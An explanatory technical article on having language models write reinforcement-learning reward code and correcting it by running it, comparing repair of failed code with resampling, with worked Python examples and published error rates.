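# Correcting Model-Written Reward Code by Running It in a Simulator

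## Reward code, simulators and the origin of the correction loop

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. The reward function calculates that number. People traditionally wrote reward functions by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also had large language models write them as short Python programs (reward code) that score a robot or a game character at every step of its training. Reward code can crash, and the common remedy is to run it, return the error message to a language model and ask for a corrected version. People apply the same remedy to control code, which picks a robot's actions directly, without a training step.

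### One task: lifting a cube

Lift Cube is a task in ManiSkill2, a public collection of simulated robot tasks. A Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, has to pick up a cube and raise it by 0.2 metres. *TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used this task to test reward code written by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time.

The state of the arm and cube consists of the angles and speeds of the joints and the positions of the gripper and cube. An action is a list of seven numbers between −1 and 1 that shifts and turns the gripper and opens or closes its fingers. The goal of training is to improve the policy, which is the rule that takes in a state and outputs an action. In practice, the policy is a small neural network. A simulator, which is a program that computes how bodies move and collide, then works out the next state. The reward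 function scores the step, and the cycle repeats. In the ManiSkill2 experiments, one attempt lasted 100 or 200 steps, depending on the training algorithm. The record of an attempt is called a rollout.

Perez, Proux and colleagues (2023), in *LARG², Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation*, give the standard notation, M = {S, A, T, ρ₀, R}. S holds the possible states and A the possible actions. T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action, and ρ₀ the probability of each starting state. R turns a state into a number. Training looks for a policy π, a map from S to A, that makes this sum as large as possible on average:

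r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. Xie and colleagues set γ to 0.95 for one of their two algorithms on ManiSkill2, so a point received fifty steps from now counts for about 0.08 of a point received now. Of the five items in M, only R defines the task, while the other four describe the robot and its world. The same arm can therefore learn a different skill if only R is changed.

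The agent trains in simulation because it needs so much practice. Perez and colleagues ran 2,048 copies of their tabletop at once, and a simulated arm that slams into a table does no damage. Simulation also makes the reward easier to write, because the simulator stores the cube's exact position as a variable that reward code can read. When Xie and colleagues moved their policies to a real arm, they had to estimate that position with a depth camera and a model that picks out objects in images.

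### Sparse and dense reward

The simplest reward for Lift Cube, called a sparse reward, is 1 when the cube is 20 centimetres up and 0 otherwise. This defines the goal clearly but gives the agent little to learn from. An untrained arm moves mostly at random and may never grasp and lift the cube, and while every score is 0 the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, measured this problem in a small grid-world game where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. After 3,000 practice runs on the sparse reward alone, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time.

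A dense reward gives partial credit along the way. The function below is a shortened version of one that GPT-4 wrote for Lift Cube.

```python
def reward(gripper, cube, grasped, height):
    r = 1 - np.tanh(5 * np.linalg.norm(cube - gripper))
    if grasped:
        r += 1
        r += 1 - np.tanh(5 * abs(0.2 - height))
    return r
```

The second line measures the distance from gripper to cube in metres and turns it into a score that rises towards 1 as the gap closes (tanh is a curve that flattens at 1 for large inputs). The score per step is about 0.01 at half a metre and 0.54 at ten centimetres. A secure grip adds 1. Once the cube is gripped, the fifth line adds as much as 1 more as the cube nears a height of 0.2 metres. The total therefore ranges from almost 0 to 3, and it increases gradually both as the gripper approaches the cube and as it lifts it. GPT-4's full version replaced these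 partial scores with a flat 5 points once the cube was up and the arm had come to rest.

Partial credit has a price. In the shortened function, an arm that grips the cube and never lifts it still collects about 2.24 points per step, three quarters of the maximum. Theory offers one safe recipe. Write the dense reward as R + F, the original reward plus an addition. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if the addition has the form

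F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows s and Φ is any score of how promising a state is. Added up with discounting over a rollout, these terms cancel in pairs and leave only the values at the start and the end, so no detour in the middle can pay. Wang and colleagues point out that the reward code in their experiments does not keep to this form and carries no such guarantee. A bonus at every step can even favour an agent that puts off finishing.

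### Why researchers turned to language models

Writing dense rewards is slow, and people are not very good at it. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were sub-optimal.

Before language models, there were already alternatives to writing rewards by hand. One can infer a reward from recordings of experts doing the task, or fit a neural network to people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Xie and colleagues object that both take considerable human effort or data, and that nobody can read the resulting network to see what it rewards. Perez and colleagues raise another problem: a robot that must learn many tasks needs a reward for each, and people can't write them by hand fast enough.

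Reward code is text, so a person can read it and change a line. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) explains that once the function exists, the training run needs no further calls to the language model. This saves computation when training has to score every step of thousands of rollouts. Language models are also trained on a great deal of Python, which is partly why Xie and colleagues described the robot and its surroundings to GPT-4 as a set of Python classes. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained with GPT-4's reward code matched or beat those trained with expert-written code in success rate and speed of learning.

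Still, the first draft may fail, because the model writes it from an incomplete description and without running the code. In one example from Perez and colleagues, the function mixed data in the graphics card's memory with data in the main processor's memory, and the program stopped with an error. Xie and colleagues found that roughly one function in ten had a fault before any correction. Ma and colleagues add that a first draft that runs can still be a poor reward for the task.

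### The correction loop

The details vary from system to system, but the procedure has five steps.

1. A person or a script gives the language model a description of the robot and its surroundings, the task in words, and the name, inputs and outputs of the function to write. The model returns reward code.
2. A script runs the code. Perez and colleagues ran it on placeholder inputs, meaning made-up values of the right type. Wang and colleagues do much the same inside a sandbox, a closed-off space where the code can use only a short list of harmless functions.
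3. If the code crashes, the Python interpreter prints a traceback, a text that names the error and the line. The script catches it.
4. The script sends the traceback and the faulty code to a language model and asks for a fix.
5. The script runs the new version. It stops when the code finishes without an error or when it reaches a limit on attempts, and otherwise goes back to the traceback. Wang and colleagues allow three retries.

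A correction round consists of running the code, returning the failure to the model and receiving a revision. Repair means asking the model to change the failed code. The alternative, resampling, is to discard the code and ask for a new version without showing the model the error.

Checking reward code on placeholder inputs before training catches errors such as a mistyped variable name. This can save a good deal of time, since Xie and colleagues needed between half an hour and ten hours to train one policy on a ManiSkill2 task. Other faults appear only when the function runs on real states. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that explains the behaviour of trained agents, catches these faults in the simulation and returns the errors, together with advice from a second language model acting as a debugger.

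The correction loop does not change the language model itself. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve agents through feedback in words, classifies error messages and other execution results as feedback at the time of use. Such feedback changes the current answer, but the model starts the next task as it was before. Training changes the policy, and in the plain version of the loop that training has not yet begun.

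### Three questions about the code

The loop ends when the code runs. How good the code is remains open, and it helps to keep three questions apart. Ma and colleagues' definition of the problem is useful here. They look for the reward code R that makes

F(A(R))

as large as possible. A is the training algorithm, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. F is the fitness function, a separate score of how well that policy does the task. For Lift Cube, F could be the share of rollouts in which the cube reaches its height.

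An execution check tests whether the code runs. It concerns only R and takes moments. A failure is an execution error, such as bad syntax, a missing variable or arrays with mismatched shapes.

Testing whether an agent learns from reward code requires computing A(R), which means training a policy, and then scoring that policy with F. Code that runs without errors can still be a poor reward. In one of Xie and colleagues' door-opening rewards, GPT-4 left out the term for how far the door had moved. The code was valid Python, but the agent learned poorly.

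A high score on F shows that the code rewards what the person meant only if F itself captures that intent. If F checks only the height of the cube, a policy that flings the cube at the ceiling counts as a success. This is an error of intent, which no traceback will report. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls the dependence on F a serious limitation of Ma and colleagues' system, which refines reward functions automatically but needs somebody to define good performance.

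Each check in this list takes more time or effort than the one before it, from a moment of computing to hours of training to a person's judgement. This is probably one reason the execution check became standard so early.

### From 2023 to the present

The practice of returning errors to a language model predates its use with robots. Xie and colleagues present their version as a continuation of work from 2022 and 2023 on general code generation. Three systems then set the pattern for reward code within about five months.

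LARG², from Naver Labs Europe in June 2023, added automatic correction from the Python interpreter's exceptions, followed by a functional test that the model also wrote. This loop was mostly for getting the code to run. Text2Reward, in September 2023, combined correction from execution errors with feedback from people who watched videos of the trained policy and could notice if the robot was doing something nobody had asked for. Eureka, from NVIDIA and three American universities in October 2023, added a search over many candidate functions to find ones the agent could learn from, guided by a summary of how training had gone.

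*Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, lists reward design with language models among the most common reinforcement-learning techniques in robotics. Wang and colleagues cover the retry loop in two sentences under the heading of safety and validation, and spend the rest of their paper on code that runs but still fails. Tayal and colleagues' survey traces the work from Eureka and Text2Reward to newer systems, including CARD, which uses recorded behaviour to revise reward code without a new training run for every revision, and PROF, which extends the approach to agents that learn from stored data. They also write that the feedback in such systems must compile, execute and accurately reflect the original intent. This standard does not directly address whether an agent can learn from the code, which has been the focus of much of the recent engineering.

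*RDA* (2026) has GPT-5 look at the rollouts to work out what went wrong, whereas Eureka's feedback consists of statistics on each part of the reward. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short subtasks and has a language model write a simpler reward for each, on the grounds that earlier methods treat the task as a whole and so often need human feedback or an extensive search.

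## What running the code reveals

There are four levels of checking for a reward function: parsing the code, calling it on placeholder inputs, running it briefly in the simulator, and using it to train a policy in full, which can take ten hours. Each level takes longer than the one before and exposes faults that the earlier ones miss.

In the version of the short Lift Cube reward below, the fifth line reads the target height from a variable, `goal_height`, where the earlier version had the number 0.2. Nothing in the program defines that variable.

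```python
def reward(gripper, cube, grasped, height):
    r = 1 - np.tanh(5 * np.linalg.norm(cube - gripper))
    if grasped:
        r += 1
        r += 1 - np.tanh(5 * abs(goal_height - height))
    return r
```

### Four levels of checking

When Python parses a program, it turns the text into a tree of instructions without running them. This takes milliseconds and needs no simulator. A missing bracket, a wrong indent or a sentence of explanation that the language model left in the code produces a syntax error. The function above parses without error because Python looks up a variable only when it reaches the line that uses it. A linter, a program that inspects code without running it, can also compare the names in the code with a list of names that exist. Wang and colleagues use this kind of check to find undocumented data fields and invalid action numbers.

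At the next level, a script calls the function on placeholder inputs. Here it would pass in two positions of three numbers each, a height and a value for `grasped`, then check whether the function returns a number. The call takes well under a second once somebody has prepared the inputs. It can expose a missing package, a reference to a property that an object lacks, or arithmetic on lists of different lengths. In ManiSkill2, the gripper's position has three numbers and its orientation has four, so subtracting one from the other causes a shape error. The arm's joint angles and joint speeds are both lists of seven numbers, so code that confuses them runs without an error.

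The call exposes the missing `goal_height` only if the placeholder makes `grasped` True. Python then reaches the fifth line and prints a NameError. If `grasped` is False, Python skips the indented lines and returns a number. Each call follows only one path through the function, so testing every path requires a set of inputs for each branch.

A short simulator run replaces the placeholders with real states and shows where the two differ. It takes seconds or minutes, depending on the simulator. The mix-up of graphics-card and main memory that Perez and colleagues described stays hidden if all the placeholders are in main memory. The run also tests whether the simulator can use what the function returns. In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rewards for a robot hand with touch sensors, and their training program needs both the total reward and a dictionary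 of its parts. A function that returns only the total can run without error when called on its own and then stop the training program. Testing code that compares the present step with the previous one takes at least two steps in a row.

Even so, the faulty Lift Cube reward would probably pass a short run. An untrained arm is unlikely to grip the cube in a hundred steps, so Python probably won't run the fifth line. During full training, the arm learns to approach the cube and eventually grips it. Python then runs the fifth line, and the program stops because of an undefined variable.

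Division by zero can stay hidden even longer. Suppose a reward for a fleet of trucks divides their total delay by the number of trucks still on the road. The calculation fails only after the last truck has arrived, so a test that covers only the first few simulated hours would miss the error. Similarly, a reward that divides by the distance to a target may not fail until a well-trained policy brings that distance to exactly zero.

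With ordinary Python numbers, an invalid operation such as taking the logarithm of zero raises an error and gives a traceback. NumPy and PyTorch, two libraries that reward code often uses for arrays, normally return infinity or a special value meaning "not a number" and continue running, though NumPy prints a warning. Such a value can pass from the reward into the policy's network and ruin the training run, with no traceback to return to a language model. Checking at every step that the reward is finite takes almost no time and turns the problem into an ordinary error. Reward code can also avoid the invalid operation. In a chair-pushing task, one of GPT-4's rewards for Xie and colleagues adds 0.00001 to a distance before taking its logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The expert-written reward for the same task has the same safeguard.

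The table sorts execution errors by cause. An error may surface later than the listed check if it is in a branch that the check does not run.

| Cause | Example | Cheapest check that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A missing closing bracket | Parsing |
| Names | A variable, property or package that does not exist | Placeholder call, or a linter |
| Shape or type | Three numbers minus four numbers | Placeholder call |
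| Mismatch with the simulator | One returned item where the training program expects two | Short simulator run |
| Arithmetic | Division by a quantity that is zero only in a rare state | Often full training |

Xie and colleagues suggest evaluating what the code means before training begins, to reduce the resources spent on full training. Field and colleagues added a trial run between the short test and full training. Their full run takes 8 billion simulation steps, which is more than 12 years of simulated time at 20 steps per second. The trial run for each candidate reward takes 150 million steps, or about 87 simulated days. They use it to see whether a policy makes any progress, but a run of that length should also expose most crashes.

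### The faults in GPT-4's first drafts

Xie and colleagues checked 200 reward functions by hand to count how often each kind of fault occurs. GPT-4 wrote the functions for ten ManiSkill2 tasks, with ten per task from zero-shot prompts and ten from few-shot prompts. Zero-shot prompts describe the robot, its surroundings and the task but include no example of finished reward code. Few-shot prompts add one example, the reward code for the most similar task in a small library, but leave out the expert's solution to the task itself. GPT-4 received no error messages, so the counts describe first drafts.

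| Result | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Used a property that belongs to another class | 6% | 4% |
| Invented a property that does not exist | 3% | 2% |
| Bad syntax or mismatched shapes | 3% | 3% |
| Imported a function from the wrong package | 1% | 1% |
| Ran correctly | 87% | 90% |

A Python class describes a kind of object. The prompt used one class for cubes and another for movable parts, such as the handle of a tap. A tap handle has a joint position, stored as `qpos`, but a cube does not, so code that reads a cube's `qpos` makes the kind of error in the table's top row. Code that reads a cube's `weight`, which appears in none of the classes, makes the kind of error in the row below. Python raises an AttributeError in both cases. The traceback identifies the object that lacks the property, but only the class descriptions show whether the property exists elsewhere.

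These two kinds of error account for 15 of the 23 failures. Although the prompt listed the simulator's contents, GPT-4 made mistakes about them more often than about Python syntax, which it seldom got wrong. A worked example might help because it shows the right names in use, but the gap between 87% and 90% doesn't establish that, since with 100 functions per method, chance alone could easily produce a difference of three.

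The paper's count refers to ten ManiSkill2 tasks, but its task list has seven for ManiSkill2 and ten for Meta-World, another collection of manipulation tasks. The results come from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to current models. They do show what the correction loop had to handle at the time. Once GPT-4 received the error messages, the error rate fell to nearly zero.

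### Questions about the simulator before any code

A larger count gave a similar overall rate for a newer model on a very different problem. Wei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model*, studied truck platooning, in which trucks save fuel by driving close behind one another. Their simulator moves 100 trucks through a network of 41 cities around the Yangtze River Delta. The trucks can form platoons by waiting for each other at a city, changing speed on the road, or both. Each option is paired with two versions of the goal, one that counts only the benefit of platooning and one that also counts delays, which makes six scenarios.

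Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, write 100 reward functions for each scenario, in 25 batches of four. They did this both with and without first having the model analyse the simulator's source code, and recorded which functions ran.

| Result | Without analysis | With analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined or nonexistent variable | 34 | 0 |
| Syntax error | 15 | 4 |
| Error while running, such as division by zero | 6 | 0 |
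| Ran without error | 545 of 600 (90.83%) | 596 of 600 (99.33%) |

The number of working functions per scenario ranged from 87 to 93 without the analysis and was 99 or 100 with it. The 87 came from the most complicated scenario, where trucks can both wait and change speed and the reward must balance platooning against delay.

The analysis consists of questions that GPT-4o answers before it writes any reward code. They cover four subjects:

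- which software packages the simulator uses;
- what the states, observations and actions are;
- how the trucks interact, including when two of them count as a platoon;
- which variables and functions matter for the task.

The model then writes the function with the answers in its context. This is probably why undefined variables disappeared. The model can copy the relevant names it has just listed, whereas before it had to find them in a long program while also working out a reward.

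A drop from 55 failures to 4 is far too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. The preliminary step also gives GPT-4o some background on platooning and prescribes the basic structure of the reward function. The experiment tests the step only as a whole, so the questions may not account for the whole drop. The step adds some text for the model to read and write, which takes little compute compared with even one training run. The four remaining failures were mainly missing closing brackets, which a parser finds in milliseconds.

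The six runtime errors are best read as a minimum. A division by zero is counted only if the test reaches the state that causes it, and an undefined variable only if the test enters the branch that uses it. Wei and colleagues report whether each function could run properly, but not how long the test was.

### Two meanings of "semantic error"

Wei and colleagues label the undefined variables "semantic errors". Other papers use the word differently, which makes their figures easy to misread. Wang and colleagues have a category called semantic or API misunderstanding (an API is the set of names and functions through which one program uses another). It includes requests for undocumented data, which often crash, and code that gets the meaning of an action wrong. If the number 4 stands for "drop" and the reward code treats it as "pick up", the function runs without an error and rewards the agent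 for dropping the key. Xie and colleagues describe a reward as "semantically correct but practically sub-optimal", meaning that it expresses the instruction but trains a policy poorly.

An undefined variable is an execution error, while confusing "drop" with "pick up" is an error of intent. The zero in the platooning table refers only to undefined variables, so it does not show that GPT-4o always understood the task. One of the paper's examples suggests that it did not always do so. In the scenario where trucks change speed and delays do not matter, the prompt told GPT-4o to ignore time. The best of its initial reward functions ran without error but still included a term for time.

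### Listing every variable in the signature

Another way to prevent wrong variable names is to list all the correct ones in the function's signature, the opening statement that gives the function's name and inputs. The signature in the Lift Cube example has four inputs. Field and colleagues worked with a robot hand that has to turn an object in the air with its fingertips. Its simulator offers more than 70 variables, including contact forces, fingertip positions and the object's speed, compared with about ten in the examples in Ma and colleagues' Eureka.

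Field and colleagues started from Eureka's prompt, which shows a generic function signature and leaves the model to find suitable inputs in the simulator's code. The models often produced syntax errors or gave variables the wrong type. The revised prompt contains a complete signature with the name and type of every available variable, such as `kp_dist: float` for a single number and `fingertip_pos: torch.Tensor` for an array. The model can copy this signature and only has to write the function body.

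The reward functions go through TorchScript, which compiles PyTorch code before it runs. Unlike ordinary Python, TorchScript checks names and types throughout the function, including in branches that a test call would skip, so it would reject `goal_height` before the simulator had taken a step. It is also stricter about what it accepts, so a line that uses NumPy may fail here even if it works in another project.

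Although the list of variables was long, the best reward function from each of five language models used between 5 and 12 of them, compared with 66 in the reward written by human experts. The signature served mostly as a reference, much as GPT-4o's own answers did in the platooning study.

Field and colleagues write that the complete signature greatly reduced code failures, but they give no failure rates from before and after the change. They do compare the trained hands' performance. With the complete signature, the share of episodes that scored above 1 on the fitness function rose from 0% to 84% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 31% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 0% to 28% for o3-mini. It stayed at 10% for Llama 3.1 and at 16% for DeepSeek-R1. In all of these runs, the model also set the sizes of the success bonus and failure penalty. Without that, no model got above 0%, whatever the signature. Fewer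 crashes may partly explain the improvement, but a signature that makes the variables clearer could also lead to better rewards among the functions that run.

The share of functions that ran varied a great deal between models:

| Model | Functions that ran |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% |
| o3-mini | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 45% |

The two at the top are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The figure for GPT-4o is more surprising, since the same model reached about 91% in the platooning study without any preliminary analysis. The robot hand's many additional variables and the stricter compiler probably explain much of the difference. An execution-error rate depends on the simulator and prompt as well as the model, so it may not carry over to another project.

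This also makes it hard to say how much newer models have improved. In 2026 Wang and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a complete description of the interface, and every reward function they went on to evaluate passed the syntax and interface checks. This is encouraging, but it can't be compared with the first-draft rates above because the retry loop had already filtered out faulty code. The loop rejected 29 attempted revisions by DeepSeek V4 Pro.

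## Repairing failed code or sampling again

Reward code that crashes can be repaired or sampled again. The main difference is how each option can affect the parts of the reward that were already right.

### The repair loop

The repair loop is short enough to give in full as pseudocode.

```
code   = model(task description, function signature)
rounds = 0
repeat:
    error = run(code, test inputs, time limit)
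    if there is no error:   return code
    if rounds == limit:     stop and report failure
    code   = model(request to fix, error, code)
    rounds = rounds + 1
```

Wang and colleagues allow three retries. With that limit, the script calls the model at most four times, once for the draft and three times for repairs. Perez and colleagues mention "several iterations" without giving a number. The test inputs should stay the same from round to round. If the script draws new random inputs each time, a faulty function may pass only because they avoid the faulty branch.

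The time limit stops code that would never finish. Perez and colleagues tested StarCoder, an open code-writing model from 2023, on 32 tabletop tasks by having it write functions that choose a target position for a cube. One function drew random positions in a loop that was supposed to stop once a helper function, `check_valid`, approved a position. The helper's body contained only comments, which Python rejects as a syntax error. A model can remove that error by adding the word `pass`, but the helper then returns nothing, which Python treats as False, so the loop runs forever.

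That function also had blanks such as `<max-value-for-x>` where numbers belonged. The correction loop is limited by the ability of the model that does the repairs. Even after the loop, only 4 of StarCoder's 32 functions ran, and only one of those gave a valid position. With gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the same period, 28 of 32 passed the validation test.

### The contents of the repair prompt

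The repair prompt used by Perez and colleagues contains a request to fix the error, the text of the exception and the failed function. Python prints several exceptions if a new one occurs while the program is handling an earlier one. Their script keeps only the latest, which shortens the prompt but sometimes removes an earlier exception that shows the cause.

Their printed example is the mix-up of graphics-card and main memory: at line 38 of a reward function, PyTorch found tensors (its arrays) on two devices. These two lines, written here as an illustration, produce the same error:

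```python
goal = torch.tensor([0.65, -0.35, 0.82])
distance = torch.norm(object_pos - goal, dim=-1)
```

The simulator keeps `object_pos` on the graphics card. PyTorch normally creates a new tensor in main memory, so `goal` ends up there and the subtraction fails. The traceback points to the second line, although the fault is in the first, so the model needs to see the whole function and not only the line where execution stopped. A good repair adds `device=object_pos.device` when creating `goal`.

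A model could also write `object_pos.cpu() - goal`, which copies the cube's position to main memory. This version passes when the function is tested on its own, but it returns a reward in main memory. In Perez and colleagues' multi-task experiments, the complete reward is the sum of a generated part and a fixed part that covers things like lifting the cube. If the fixed part is on the graphics card, adding the two parts fails with the same message. The script would have to test the complete reward to catch this.

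Preventing a common fault takes less work than repairing it every time, because a guideline in the first prompt can prevent the same failed run for every later function. The first prompt in Ma and colleagues' system includes an instruction to put new tensors on the same device as the inputs. Perez and colleagues also reserve part of their first prompt for guidelines against frequent errors, and suggest that the correction loop can collect these automatically.

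Another of Perez and colleagues' repair prompts has a more awkward error, from a task to put a cube in the top right corner of the table. The function's signature gave the return type as a tuple, a Python container for several values, but the description below it specified a single tensor of three numbers. The model followed the signature and returned a tuple with one tensor inside, which a checking script rejected because it accepts only the tensor itself. The original prompt also required the signature to stay unchanged, so the repaired function has to return a tensor even though its signature still specifies a tuple.

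The same function had a worse problem. It drew the cube's x-coordinate from the whole length of the table and its y-coordinate from 0 to 0.4. A companion prompt for the same task explains that positive y is the left side, so the function appears to scatter its targets over the left half of the table. The model's prompt leaves out this explanation, so the model had no way to tell left from right. The exception concerns only the tuple. If the model fixes only that, the loop ends with a function that runs but sends the cube to the wrong place.

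In this case the repair prompt at least contains the task, because the function's docstring (the description at the top of its code) repeats it. One of the generated reward functions in the paper has no docstring, so with a repair prompt built from that function, the model would have to infer the reward's purpose from the variable names.

### Errors that arise during play

Some reward functions crash only after training has begun. In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write rewards for agents in Minecraft, a game in which players explore and mine a world made of blocks. GPT-4 also reviews each function before training, but it misses some errors. If a function crashes while the agent is playing, the system sends the traceback to the component that writes the rewards, which then revises the code. The paper's examples of such errors are misunderstood inputs, indexes beyond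 the end of a list, and missing dictionary keys.

A Python dictionary stores values under names called keys. Each reward function in this system receives a dictionary to carry information from one step to the next. In the tree-finding task, for example, GPT-4's code stored the distance to a tree at each step and rewarded the agent for getting closer. The dictionary is empty on the first step, so code that looks up the previous distance without checking whether it exists will stop with a KeyError.

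Repairing this error carelessly can ruin a reward. The next function, an illustration that is not from the paper, is meant to keep the agent away from lava, which often kills agents searching for diamonds. It returns −2 if the agent is closer to lava than it was one step earlier.

```python
def lava_penalty(lava, memory):
    penalty = -2 if lava < memory["lava"] else 0
    memory["lava"] = lava
    return penalty
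```

On the first step, Python finds no `lava` key in the memory and raises a KeyError. A model might return this repair:

```python
def lava_penalty(lava, memory):
    try:
        penalty = -2 if lava < memory["lava"] else 0
        memory["lava"] = lava
        return penalty
    except KeyError:
        return 0
```

The penalty never applies if the code catches the exception and returns zero. The exception occurs before Python reaches the line that stores the distance, so the memory is still empty on the second step, the lookup fails again, and the function returns zero again. Returning zero looks reasonable on the first step because there is no earlier distance to compare with. No traceback appears because the code now catches the exception.

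A missing penalty could reverse the sign of the reward in Li and colleagues' system. The system adds up the partial scores that guide the agent along the way, keeps only the sign of the total, and multiplies it by 0.1. Suppose the agent earns 1 for entering a new place and loses 2 for walking towards lava. If it walks towards lava through an unexplored tunnel, the scores add up to 1 − 2 = −1, which gives a reward of −0.1. Without the penalty, the total is 1 and the reward is +0.1, so the agent is rewarded for approaching lava as long as the ground is new.

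A better repair replaces `memory["lava"]` with `memory.get("lava", lava)` in the original function. This uses the present distance if the memory has no earlier one, so the first step scores zero and the next line stores the distance as intended. Both repairs return zero on the first step, so a test needs at least two calls in a row to distinguish them. If the agent is closer to the lava in the second call, the better repair returns −2 and the careless one returns 0.

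A late crash is also a problem because the policy may have already trained for hours on the scores that the function returned before it failed. If the repair changes those scores, the policy has partly learned the wrong task, and restarting training may be safer.

### Discarding the code

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue against repairing failed code in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, because the model may alter the reward's original logic to correct the error. Their system, CARD, runs each new function in a short test. If the test reports an error, CARD discards the function and asks the model for another without showing it the error, up to 10 attempts. In a separate step, CARD revises working rewards using feedback from training.

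Sampling again prevents the careless lava repair, because the model has no exception to catch. But it can lose the original logic too. If the failed draft contained a good lava penalty and one missing bracket, the next draft may run perfectly but have no lava penalty. Sun and colleagues' argument is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Their ablation experiments, which change one part of the system at a time, vary the number of revisions, the kinds of feedback and the choice of language model, but do not include a version that repairs the failed code.

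The experiments do show how often the system had to discard a function. Sun and colleagues used six tasks from ManiSkill2 and six from Meta-World, with a later version of GPT-4 than Xie and colleagues had used. On average, 12% of CARD's functions failed to run, compared with 48% of Text2Reward's first drafts. Xie and colleagues had found a much lower rate, 13%, for Text2Reward drafts without an example. Sun and colleagues report that the model often used undefined variables or ignored the required template. CARD's prompt gives a comment and a type for each variable and forbids the model to invent new ones, which may partly explain why fewer of its functions failed.

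The 12% rests on few functions. CARD needs three working functions for each task, a draft and two revisions, and the published failure rates fit a single run per task:

| Task | Failure rate | Failed calls that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 40% | 2 of 5 |
| Lift a cube | 25% | 1 of 4 |
| Open a cabinet door | 25% | 1 of 4 |
| Open a cabinet drawer | 57% | 4 of 7 |
| Each of the other eight tasks | 0% | 0 of 3 |

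If this reading is right, the discard rule required only eight extra calls to the model to get 36 working functions, although a few more failures on one task would have changed the average noticeably.

### Sixteen samples at a time

Ma and colleagues ask for 16 versions of the reward function in every iteration, without waiting to see whether one fails. The model writes each version without seeing the others. If each fails with probability p, the probability that two both fail is p × p, and the probability that all K versions fail is

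p^K

If each function a model writes has a probability p = 0.7 of failing to run, independently of the others, the chance that all K = 16 fail is p^K, or about 0.33%. The model will therefore nearly always produce at least one that runs. Ma and colleagues found at least one working function among the first 16 in every environment they tried.

The table gives the probability that every version fails in 10 attempts, which is CARD's limit, and in 16. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, 48% was the average result for Text2Reward's first drafts and 88% was the worst, for unlocking a door.

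| Chance that one version fails | All 10 fail | All 16 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.06% | 0.0008% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 0.33% |
| 88% | 28% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 85% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows matter when the prompt leaves out something that the reward needs. Suppose the prompt for the door task does not include the angle of the lock. The model may guess that the simulator has a variable called `lock_angle` and write code that stops with an error. Every attempt uses the same incomplete prompt, so the model is likely to make a similar guess each time, and sixteen attempts are hardly more likely to succeed than one.

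An average failure rate can hide such a prompt. Suppose that p is 0.4 for half of the tasks and 1 for the rest. The average is 0.7, for which the formula gives a 0.33% chance that all 16 versions fail, but all 16 actually fail on half of the tasks. Repeated failure is therefore evidence about the prompt. If the first four versions fail on a randomly chosen task, the probability that p is 1 for that task is 1 / (1 + 0.4⁴), or 97.5%. Comparing the tracebacks also helps. Sixteen different errors suggest that another batch might work, but if all 16 versions stop at the same undefined variable, a developer should add it to the prompt.

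Repair has trouble with a missing variable too. The traceback shows that `lock_angle` does not exist, but not whether the simulator stores the angle, or where. The model can guess another name or delete the term. Deleting the term ends the repair loop, but the reward then no longer depends on whether the lock turns.

Sampling can lead to the same result by selection. If 15 versions crash because they use `lock_angle` and the other rewards the agent only for touching the lock, the execution check keeps only the version that runs. Ma and colleagues' prompt also tells the model not to introduce input variables that are not in the environment code it receives. A model that follows this instruction will leave out the angle from the start. Then p is low and all 16 versions may run, but none rewards the agent for unlocking the door.

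The algorithm in Ma and colleagues' paper has no separate step for a batch in which every version fails. After scoring the versions, it selects the best one and prompts the model for 16 variations on it, which is only possible if at least one version ran. Anyone building a similar system needs a rule for this case. Repeating the batch makes sense if p is 0.7, but if the prompt is missing a variable, it is better to stop and show a person the tracebacks.

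### Which to use

| | Repair | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One call per round, each waiting for the last; the prompt can be just the error and the code | One call per version, with the full description each time; calls can run at the same time |
| Diversity | Usually low, since the model edits an existing draft | Higher, since the model starts again |
| Information used | The original code and the error | The original request only |
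| Risk to the original logic | The model may delete or silence part of the reward | The draft is lost, and the check may favour versions that leave out a difficult term |

The cost of calling the model is seldom decisive. Sun and colleagues counted about 14,000 tokens (pieces of words that a model reads or writes) per task for CARD and 663,000 for Eureka, Ma and colleagues' system. Most of this 47-fold difference comes from the number of calls, which was 3 for CARD and 96 for Eureka. Ma and colleagues chose 16 versions partly to protect against crashes, but also because they train a policy with each version that runs and keep the best, so they need several that work. Someone who wants just one working function can make far fewer calls by asking again only after a failure. If each call fails with probability p = 0.7, this takes 3.3 calls on average with no limit on attempts.

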